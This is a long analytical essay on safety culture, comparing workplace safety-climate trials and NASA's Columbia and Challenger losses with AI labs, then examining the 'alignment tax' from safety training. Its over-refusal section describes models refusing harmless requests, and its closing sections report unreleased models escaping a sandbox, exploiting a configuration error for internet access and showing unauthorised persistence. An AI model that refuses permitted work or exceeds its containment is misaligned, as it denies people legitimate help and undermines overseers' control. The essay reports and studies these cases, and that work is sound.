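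Of 1,323 employees, 520 completed the surveys both before and after the programme. Safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 on a five-point scale in the teams that took part and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the control group. Self-reported safety behaviour followed a similar pattern. The teams that took part therefore improved by 0.13 points relative to the control group, about a quarter of the gain in the metalworking factory, and more than half of that difference came from the control group's decline. Bronkhorst and colleagues suggest that people who filled in safety surveys and then saw nothing happen may have decided that their employer treated safety as paperwork.

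Staff did not report a clear improvement in their supervisors' commitment to safety, even though the courses were meant to produce one. The programme also had no detectable effect on staff's opportunities to take part in safety decisions, their safety knowledge, their motivation or their compliance with safety rules. The improvement in behaviour came from voluntary acts, such as putting extra effort into making the workplace safer. This is somewhat encouraging for a lab that wants people to propose tests nobody has required, but the behaviour was self-reported.

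Bronkhorst and colleagues also asked participants whether the programme had changed any working procedures. Those who said yes reported a better climate and safer behaviour, even after adjusting for their answers before the programme. Climate was much more closely linked to a supervisor's enthusiasm for the programme than to new procedures, but behaviour was linked about equally to both. People may judge priorities largely by their supervisor but still need the work itself to change before they act differently. These links are correlations within the group that took part, so they have the same weaknesses as the surveys of railway workers.

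Researchers tested a programme called B-SAFE on eight construction sites around Boston. Inspectors scored each site every week, posters displayed the results, and foremen received reports that mentioned safe practices as well as hazards. If a site met its monthly goal, everyone got a free lunch and a chance to win a prize such as a parking pass. After adjusting for differences between the sites, the researchers found that the programme raised safety climate by 1.6 points on a 50-point scale. The effect was just short of statistical significance before the analysis accounted for how the sites were paired, and climate fell slightly at one of the four sites that used the programme. The trial was too small to detect a change in injuries. The effect on climate is also hard to attribute to communication alone, because the lunches gave workers a reason to care about the score.

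Zohar has since tested the factory method in a trial covering 28 hospital wards and 445 nurses. *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* (Zohar, 2016), a slide presentation, reports an improvement in patient safety climate. The trial is relevant to AI labs because a nurse's mistake, like an alignment researcher's, mostly hurts someone else. But the report is brief and comes from the method's inventor, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

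Reviews of the wider literature offer only limited support for attempts to improve safety climate. *A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* found 19 studies. All used communication or training, and about half only compared the same workplaces before and after. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 studies of all kinds of safety programmes, published up to July 2015. It found modest, short-term effects for attempts to improve safety climate and stronger ones for engineering controls, such as machine guards, which work whether or not anyone decides to use them. In *If you want to prevent accidents at work*, a summary for Sociology Lens, the review's lead author added that the team found no eligible studies of attempts to change safety culture.

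*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes two programmes for loggers that illustrate the difference. One gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives, and had no detectable effect on injuries. The other replaced hand-held saws with tree-cutting machines and reduced the odds of injury by about 73%. The nearest equivalent in a lab might be a release system that blocks a model's publication until the test results are in, however the team lead talks about them.

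### Words and conduct

In the factory trial, the researchers changed what supervisors knew about their own conversations but didn't give them a script, so the supervisors could respond however they liked. A supervisor who has just set a target for sounding more concerned about safety might also start checking the lifting cables, and workers would notice that as well.

The safety climate questionnaire asked mostly about supervisors' conduct. Workers rated statements such as "Insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable" and whether the supervisor often checked that they were following the rules. A higher score could mean either that the supervisor had become stricter or that a few caring remarks had improved the workers' general opinion of the supervisor. Zohar and Polachek also measured how much supervisors watched for mistakes and rule violations, and this barely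 changed in either group. That counts against supervisors simply policing their teams more closely, but they may have changed in other ways, such as giving people more time.

The drop in workload suggests that they may have done that. Workload was measured by asking, for example, how often people had to work really fast. If supervisors who talked less about deadlines also enforced them less, the teams had more time to work safely, and the trade-off itself had eased. Zohar and Polachek published no production figures, so readers cannot check whether the safer teams also produced less. In the three-plant study, by contrast, senior managers received reports that included productivity data, which Zohar and Luria said showed no loss. Those reports came as close as anything in these trials to telling people that safety does not reduce productivity, and they went to senior managers with data to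 support the claim.

Zohar's theory that workers look for what the organisation rewards is another reason not to expect much from words alone. One of Zohar's slides on the factory trial reads "It's the reward system, stupid", after Bill Clinton's campaign slogan. If the theory is right, a lab that changed only its wording might see a brief improvement, until staff noticed that the same kind of work still got people promoted.

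The trials also show only that supervisors can improve a mediocre safety climate by talking more about safety. They don't show whether describing safety as a cost makes a good climate worse, which is the worry about AI labs. The two effects may differ in size. People might ignore a manager's complaints about a test but respond to real concern, or a single sarcastic remark about the safety team might undo months of encouragement.

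A lab could study the effect of cost framing directly by requiring every team to run the same two-week safety test and pushing back every launch date by the same amount. It could ask a randomly chosen half of the team leads to announce the test as a delay and the rest to announce it as part of finishing the model. Researchers could then count how many people in each group proposed further tests or reported doubts about the results.

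## How does pressure to deliver weaken safety in engineering organisations, and are AI labs similar?

Organisations under pressure to deliver reward people for small savings of time and money, and the danger in each saving usually doesn't show until much later. Someone who blames this pressure for poor safety can accept that the supervisors in Zohar's trials changed their teams by talking differently, and still think talk is a minor influence. On this view, a lab with a fixed launch date and a rival about to release will cut its tests, whatever its managers call the tests. The evidence for this view comes mainly from accident investigations, which are detailed but can't show what would have happened under a looser schedule.

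AI labs work under similar pressure, which is probably more dangerous in some ways than it is in railways and factories. In particular, people outside the labs bear most of the risk, and nobody knows exactly where safe practice ends.

### How practice drifts towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the classic account of this process. Jens Rasmussen had studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and had come to distrust operator error as an explanation for accidents.

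Rasmussen's model starts from the fact that every job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. Instructions can't foresee all the conditions of a working day, so people almost never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing exactly that. This freedom has three limits, beyond which the firm goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Within those limits, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules.

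The variations start out random, but people keep the ones that save effort and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both preferences move the work away from exhaustion and bankruptcy and towards the limit of safety, even if nobody decides to be less safe.

People get little warning as they approach that limit. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so when someone weakens one, the others still hold and nothing happens. Whether one person's shortcut is dangerous also depends on shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments, each trying to save money, had made decisions about the ship's design, schedule, passenger numbers and crew working patterns, and none could see how the decisions combined.

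Suppose an AI lab has three safeguards: a test before release, a trial with a few users, and a system that monitors the model afterwards. Each catches 90% of serious faults independently of the others, so one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. The team responsible for each safeguard then weakens it, trusting the other two, until each catches only 70% and 27 faults in 1,000 get through. If the lab's models have two serious faults a year, the average wait for a disaster has fallen from 500 years to about 19. The lab would still have a 58% chance of going ten years without one, and its staff could easily conclude that weakening the safeguards did no harm. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a good record is weak evidence of how much protection remains.

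Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the pressure to cut cost and effort, but only while they continued, because that pressure never stops. If that is right, a manager who keeps calling tests a setback weakens the only force opposing it. But Rasmussen preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. Just widening the safety margin tends to fail, because people adapt and use up the extra room.

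Rasmussen supported the model with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift. This confirms that the model's assumptions lead to drift, as Rasmussen thought, but not that real organisations behave this way. An organisation that drifted for a while and then corrected itself would leave no court report, so nobody knows how often that happens.

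### The loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The pressure began after the Cold War, when NASA kept its ambitions but didn't get a larger budget. Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. This was partly because, from 1994, the White House budget office made NASA cover any overspending on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000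 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. NASA also cut safety staff, assuming contractors would take over their work, and investigators found one person holding at least three safety posts.

Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of that decade, told an audience in 1994 that warnings about the effect of budget cuts on shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". This is the opposite of framing safety as a cost, since he was denying that safety and savings conflicted. NASA's leaders also kept stressing how important safety was, but in the Board's view employees took more notice of the staff cuts, as Zohar's theory would predict.

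By 2001 the space station was late and over budget, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at first, but delays used up the spare time until NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. At monthly briefings for NASA's head, more than half the slides typically covered how many spare days were left. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To save time, managers authorised work over the holidays and reduced some inspections and tests.

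Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that this pressure was not excessive. The workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with the workforce. One employee said that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does".

NASA planned to refit Columbia for space station missions as soon as it landed from its last flight, which was not itself a station mission. Foam had come off one part of the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster. When it came off there again in October 2002, managers for the first time recorded it as an "action" to follow up, a less serious category than an in-flight anomaly. The deadline they set for finding the cause fell after the next launch, and they later moved it to after Columbia's.

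Engineers reviewing film of Columbia's launch noticed the strike at 9:30 the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Groups formed at several NASA centres without waiting for instructions, and engineers asked the Defense Department for images of the shuttle in orbit. Managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers hadn't used the proper channels. They then told the team assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, but didn't explain how to do so.

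This reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally have to show that a shuttle is safe to fly, but here managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers could do that only with the images they were requesting. The discouraged team did not mention the need for better images in its next presentation. A manager then summarised that presentation aloud for the mission's leaders and left out the uncertainties in the analysis.

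The same could happen before the Friday launch. A manager might refuse the two extra weeks unless the researcher first proves that the model conceals its mistakes, even though the researcher needs those weeks to find out whether it does.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance and turnaround issue, meaning that it might delay the next flight but didn't endanger this one. Ham was also due to manage the next launch. Describing a hazard by the delay it could cause is close to cost framing, and it may have made the engineers' request seem less urgent. But Ham was expressing a belief NASA had formed over years of flights that shed foam and landed safely, so the wording itself probably had little influence.

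The investigators were writing with hindsight, and they acknowledged that ambitious schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. Many projects have hard deadlines and no fatal accidents. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the loss of Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Challenger's engineers had one evening to raise the alarm, whereas Columbia's had about two weeks. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended a delay because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then voted, without their engineers, to withdraw the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

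The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the best-known study of the Challenger launch decision, attributed it to the "normalization of deviance" rather than to managers knowingly risking seven lives to save time. *Unsafe at any AUC* summarises the idea: organisations come to accept a degraded condition as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences. The shuttle's seals had behaved in unexpected ways on earlier flights, and each safe return made the problem look more acceptable. By the evening before the launch, managers could point to years of approved risk assessments. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likewise concluded that managers before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents believed the mission was safe, and so concentrated on avoiding delay.

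Vaughan's explanation complicates the argument that pressure causes the harm. Pressure helped create the false belief, but once people held it, a looser schedule that evening might not have changed their minds. Beliefs about risk can therefore do harm of their own, even if pressure produced them.

NASA also changed its wording without easing the pressure to launch. Before Challenger, it called the shuttle "operational", as if it were an airliner. Afterwards it dropped the word but still planned as though the shuttle could launch on or near any date it chose. Richard Truly, who was in charge of NASA's space flight at the time, doubted that the word had ever fooled anyone inside the programme. This gives little reason to expect that retiring the phrase "alignment tax" would fix a lab. Calling the October foam loss an "action" probably mattered more, because that label came with a due date and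 affected what work had to happen before the next launch.

Pressure of this kind doesn't require a commercial rival. *Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, correctly cites Challenger and Chernobyl as disasters that happened when competition was low, but both organisations were still in a hurry. The presidential commission on Challenger found "relentless pressure" to fly more often. At Chernobyl, according to *Unsafe at any AUC*, operators postponed a safety test into the night so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. So even if AI companies agreed to slow down, each could still set itself impossible deadlines.

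### What surveys add

Unlike investigations, which start from organisations where something went wrong, surveys can include organisations where nothing did. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 small and medium-sized organisations in industries such as construction, transport and health care. Employees reported their workload and how often they took risks, for example by ignoring safety regulations. They also rated how much their organisation valued safety and how strongly it put production first. The researchers averaged each rating across the organisation's employees to measure its safety climate and its "production pressure climate".

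Production pressure was more strongly linked to risky behaviour than safety climate was. In an organisation with more pressure than about five in six others, employees' risk-taking was roughly 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than in an average one. In an organisation that ranked equally high on safety climate, it was about 0.15 points lower than average. Heavy workloads were generally associated with more risk-taking, and the link was more than twice as strong in high-pressure organisations as in low-pressure ones.

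However, production pressure and safety climate were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.13. An organisation can apparently push hard for output and still persuade its staff that it takes safety seriously. In organisations with a better safety climate than about five in six others, the link between pressure and risk-taking was less than half as strong as in those with an average climate, so a good climate seems to reduce the harm pressure does. If this holds for AI labs, a lab that can't escape its deadlines would still benefit from a better safety climate.

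That result comes from only 33 organisations, and everyone answered once, about their own behaviour, so it can't establish cause. The measure of pressure also overlaps with talk. One of its statements reads "The main focus of this organization is on production—Everything else is secondary". An employee could agree with that because of the deadlines or because of what the boss says, so the survey can't show whether pressure or wording matters more.

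Pressure may also discourage people from reporting accidents. Ghezzi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Jiang and Probst found that feeling a conflict between safety and production harmed workers' attitudes to reporting accidents more in groups that prized productivity. The study concerned attitudes, and people may dislike reporting but still do it. If they do report less, managers lose one of the few signs that a safeguard has weakened.

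### Does safety cost firms money?

The largest study on the question suggests that safety often doesn't pay for itself, so describing it as a cost isn't simply a mistake. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive, and survived for less time.

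Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (Rosbach, 2020), an Oregon State University summary of a study. The study counted claims in which a worker missed at least three days of work or faced permanent disability. The advantage was greatest for large, old companies, while those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. Among companies with more than 100 employees, claims stopped being an advantage only when they cost just over $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any company would ever reach.

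The data don't show why. Companies that last longer have more years in which injuries can happen, and bigger ones have more people who can be hurt, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates these effects from the savings of neglecting safety. Rosbach also writes that the data refute the idea that safety improves profits, but the study measured survival, and a company can survive for decades on poor profits. The researchers accepted that some businesses are both safe and competitive, but thought these were unusual.

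The cost also depends on the precaution. Zohar and Luria reported no loss of productivity when supervisors in three plants talked more about safety, but moving a launch by two weeks is bound to cost something. Neglecting safety can also be very expensive if it leads to an accident. Recovering from the Challenger disaster cost the United States about $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle, and NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months. A manager who skips precautions will save money in most years and may have changed jobs before an accident happens.

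Framing safety as a cost is therefore partly accurate, but it leaves out the harm a test might prevent. A company has little financial reason to count that harm if other people will suffer it. Pagell and colleagues concluded that relying on the market doesn't produce safe workplaces, even though employers pay at least some of the cost when their own workers get hurt.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

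In most studies of safety climate, the workers bear the hazard themselves, which gives them a strong personal reason to resist an unsafe deadline. AI researchers mostly lack that reason. NASA is a closer match than a railway in this respect, because the managers who dismissed the foam strike weren't on the shuttle. But those managers knew who was on it, whereas a lab's staff usually can't name the people at risk.

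The financial incentives for safety are probably weaker in a lab too. In Oregon, high injury costs threatened young and fast-growing companies more than old ones, and many AI companies are both young and fast-growing. But employers faced those costs because injured workers made claims. Someone who follows a model's bad advice may not realise that the model was at fault, let alone be able to prove it.

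Delayed failures make drift more likely. *Organizational Risks* gives the example of KataGo, which played Go far better than humans until researchers discovered a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. Other AI failures are obvious at once. In another example from the chapter, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a reward during training, and by morning a model meant to write uplifting text was producing hateful and sexually explicit text, which nobody would come to see as normal. The researcher in the Friday example wants to test for a tendency to hide mistakes from users. That tendency is more like the flaw in KataGo, because a lab could release several models with it and hear no complaints.

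People in AI safety disagree about how much they can borrow from traditional safety engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has said it is a serious mistake to reject other fields' best practices wholesale, and has urged researchers to write detailed specifications of how AI systems should behave. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who used to work at an engineering firm, argues in response that engineers can test a bridge or a sensor because they know exactly what it has to do, but that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. One commenter pointed out that labs already write long specifications for current models, and another suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid.

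The essay still argues that AI researchers must find some equivalent of rigorous engineering, even though nobody yet knows what it would look like. Its author's former colleagues built equipment for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there beforehand, and it had to work the first time. The author expects highly capable AI to pose the same problem.

The lack of a specification also weakens Rasmussen's remedy, because staff can't learn to work safely near a limit that nobody can locate. At NASA, the damaged seals violated a written design requirement, so anyone who checked could see that the standard had slipped. An AI lab often has no such requirement for how honest a model must be, so its standard could fall with each release without anyone breaking a rule.

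*Unsafe at any AUC* gives more weight to the similarities. It argues that the lessons of older disasters apply to AI despite its novelty, and describes an industry that rewards releases and growth, gives safety reviewers no veto and treats development as a race. The paper relies mainly on analogy and doesn't measure conditions inside labs, and companies may differ a good deal, as the resignations and cancelled releases of recent years suggest. It also warns that a company can't simply install a safety culture. This applies to longer schedules as much as to new vocabulary, since extra time achieves little if people already believe the remaining tests are a formality.

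The paper's most practical point is that permission to raise concerns isn't enough, since the Challenger engineers had that. The organisation must also have agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will decide the matter, and accepted the short-term loss. For example, a lab could decide months before a launch that an unclear result on whether a model conceals its mistakes always means another test. The researcher would then not have to win an argument on the Wednesday before release, and it would matter much less whether the manager called the two-week delay a setback.

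## How large is the alignment tax, and what does it consist of?

In published experiments, careful alignment training usually lowers a model's test scores by a few per cent at most, while crude training can erase all the gains from reasoning training. For the leading labs, delay is now probably the larger part of the alignment tax, though it is harder to measure. Managers who tell staff that safety makes models worse are therefore often exaggerating, though they are usually right when they say that a test will delay a launch.

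### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers usually test a model on maths, science or coding problems, give it alignment training, and then test it again on the same problems. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, writes the change as

Δ = R(after) − R(before),

where R is the model's performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop, so a model that falls from 63 to 56 has paid 7 points. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax.

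Some definitions of the safety tax assume that it exists without testing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which rules out an alignment bonus by definition.

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training measures only what Leike calls the performance tax, and can mismeasure even that. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn any new ones. To find out how much of a drop is due to safety, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless material and see how much worse that copy got.

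In most of the recent experiments, "safety" also means only refusing harmful requests. A researcher who wants to delay a launch by two weeks might instead be worried that the model conceals its mistakes. Fixing that might reduce capability more or less than teaching refusals does.

### What InstructGPT lost and gained

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of early versions. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

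*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the last training step made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. They include SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and a test of French-to-English translation.

OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Scores improved on all the affected tests. The aligned model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the two reading tests and on translation. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from the original, but this made its answers noticeably less like what people preferred and never fully restored the reading scores.

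People strongly preferred the aligned models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. Raters who had not contributed to the training data had similar preferences.

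The model could get worse on the tests and still get better at the work most customers wanted, because the tests didn't resemble that work. Nearly half of the customer prompts that OpenAI categorised were requests to write something. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, which is roughly what SQuAD tests.

The training also took little computing power. The final run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. Leike's higher estimate covers the whole effort, not only the computing.

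However, InstructGPT is weak evidence about the alignment tax of training a model to refuse. OpenAI had trained it mainly to do what users asked, and it usually did so even when the result could cause harm. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so this kind of alignment was the most likely to have a small tax.

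### A much larger loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, prompted researchers to re-examine the alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three of these models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to refuse harmful questions. They used two sets of 1,000 examples each. The first, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with a short, fixed passage of thinking and a flat refusal. The second was a sample from SafeChain, an existing collection in which the model reasons at length before it refuses.

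The table shows the results for the main model, s1.1-32B. The reasoning score is the average of three maths and science tests, and the last column shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
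| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason had made it far more likely to answer harmful questions. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost completely fixed this, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points, and it still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

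That 7-point loss is uncertain because almost half of it comes from AIME, a maths contest with 30 problems, on which the model went from 12 correct answers to 9. A gap of three problems could easily be luck. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is too large and too consistent across the tests to be luck.

The results for the other two models make it harder to think of the tax as a fixed trade of capability for safety. A DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain lost only about 1 point on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. After training, a model called LIMO lost 8 points on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

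Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers teach reasoning first and safety second, but I think their results support a narrower claim. The DirectRefusal dataset contains a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then refusing, repeated five times, so the model may simply have learned to think less. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on equally short answers to harmless questions, which would have shown how much of the capability loss was related to safety.

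The training was also very basic. A DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight chips, and the researchers didn't mix in ordinary problems to maintain the model's existing abilities, though OpenAI had done something similar with InstructGPT. They describe their procedure as a simplified version of how a company would build such a model. The final training stage for R1, DeepSeek's flagship reasoning model, was meant to make the model more harmless and improve its reasoning at the same time. So the 31 points are better read as a warning about careless training than as an estimate of how much capability a large lab would lose by making a model safer.

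### Methods that shrink the loss

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes this idea further by having each model write its own safety examples. The researchers steer the model towards refusing, record its reasoning, and train it on the result. They report favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

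Other researchers protect the abilities directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest of the network to be safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the tax as forgetting and uses orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would interfere with what the model already knows. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers whose quality a program can check.

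*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues, whose method keeps safety training away from the directions that a model uses for general tasks. The method lowered scores by less than 1% on most tests and by at most 2.67% on maths and coding. At that upper limit, a model that had solved 80 of 100 coding problems would still solve 77 or 78.

That is much less than 31 points, but these results mostly come from people who are proposing a method and who choose which models and tests to report. The 2025 survey of earlier methods found that they reduced the tax but left a slight loss. There is also little public evidence about the strongest commercial models, since companies seldom let outsiders test the version from before alignment training.

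### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its skill at maths and still become less useful because it refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Standard capability tests mostly don't detect this, because questions such as geometry problems don't resemble dangerous requests. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is fatal and gets a lecture will notice that more than a one-point drop on GPQA.

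One of the "harmful" questions in *Safety Tax* asks what the f-word is in Spanish. Huang and colleagues count a correct answer as a breach of the safety rules, although a language student might well ask the same thing. If many of their questions are like that, some of the improvement in safety is over-refusal. They measured reasoning and harmful answers but not how often the trained models refused harmless questions, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

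Excessive caution can also take milder forms. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

Over-refusal in current models is hard to summarize meaningfully in a single rate. A model might refuse almost no ordinary requests but many harmless ones that mention poison or weapons, so the rate depends on which requests testers choose and how often real users make them. Developers also change their models and filters every few months, so older figures are a poor guide.

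Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect a lot of people. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the model refuses 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would correctly refuse 990 requests and wrongly refuse 9,990, so about ten of every eleven refusals would affect someone who meant no harm. Staff who read the service's customer complaints would see safety almost entirely as a nuisance, even though the model handled 99% of requests correctly. These numbers are invented, but when harmful requests are rare, most refusals can easily be mistakes.

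### How the same formula can give a bonus or a tax

Young gives a mathematical reason why safety training might damage one ability and improve another. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse, while another direction might make the model better at algebra.

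In Young's account, alignment training shifts the point by a limited distance, the budget B, because developers penalise changes that take a model too far from its original behaviour. The outcome then depends on α, the angle between the safety direction and the direction of the capability in question. The greatest possible safety gain ΔS for a given change in capability ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

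A positive ΔC means the model has become more capable. If a developer with a budget of 1 wants as much safety as possible, the whole shift goes in the safety direction, so ΔS is 1 and ΔC is cos α. At an angle of 60 degrees, ΔC is +0.5, so the model becomes both safer and more capable. At 120 degrees, ΔC is −0.5, so the model loses half a unit of capability for the same safety gain. Both values satisfy the formula, since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

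In the same way, someone who walks a kilometre due north also moves half a kilometre forwards along any line pointing 60 degrees from north, and half a kilometre backwards along any line pointing 120 degrees from north.

| Angle | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain if capability stays the same | Young's "tax rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
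| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 120 degrees, a developer who refuses to give up any capability can still get 87% of the possible safety gain. The entire half-unit loss of capability comes from pursuing the last 13%. If real models behave like this, a lab that stops slightly short of the maximum safety gain would lose very little capability, and arguments about the alignment tax would mostly concern that last portion of the gain.

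In the table, the bonus at 60 degrees and the tax at 120 have the same "tax rate", 0.25, because Young defines the rate as the square of cos α, and squaring removes the minus sign. The hard case, in which any safety gain takes away almost as much capability, is at an angle near 180 degrees. Young places it near 0 degrees, but at 0 the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, which means that safety and capability rise together.

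Young makes the same mistake in explaining *Safety Tax*, arguing that reasoning suffers because its direction makes a smaller angle with safety than other abilities do. Under the formula, reasoning would suffer only if that angle were larger than 90 degrees. The formula is sound, and the "tax rate" is still a useful measure of how strongly safety and a capability affect each other, whether the effect is positive or negative.

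Young also predicts which taxes will last as models grow. Models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly by accident, and this overlap should shrink in larger models. In a simple version of the theory, 100 unrelated capabilities in a space of 4,096 dimensions produce a tax rate of about 2.4%, which leaves almost 99% of the possible safety gain available without any change in capability.

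Other overlaps come from the task and would remain at any size. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require a good model of the reader's beliefs, for instance, and making a medicine can involve the same chemistry as making a poison. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI declined to release in September 2026, may be another example. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful but may also make it more likely to work around a restriction.

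The angles of 60 and 120 degrees are only examples. Young proposes measuring the real angles before training and checking whether they predict which abilities decline, but leaves that experiment for later work. The theory also assumes small changes and describes average behaviour. Young acknowledges that protecting a model against people trying to break its safeguards probably reduces capability more.

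### Delay

Safety testing can delay a model's release without reducing its ability, so comparing scores before and after training doesn't measure this part of the alignment tax. Delay is also the part that OpenAI has recently admitted most openly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safety reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass before employees can use it, and again before the public can. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to go ahead.

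Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August that year and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because monitors had caught one of them exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

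Those pauses may not belong to the alignment tax, because the company stopped only after models had misbehaved. If the models had stayed within their limits, nobody would have needed to investigate. Some of the time that seems lost to safety was therefore lost because the models weren't safe enough. Review time is different, since even a faultless model has to wait for reviews.

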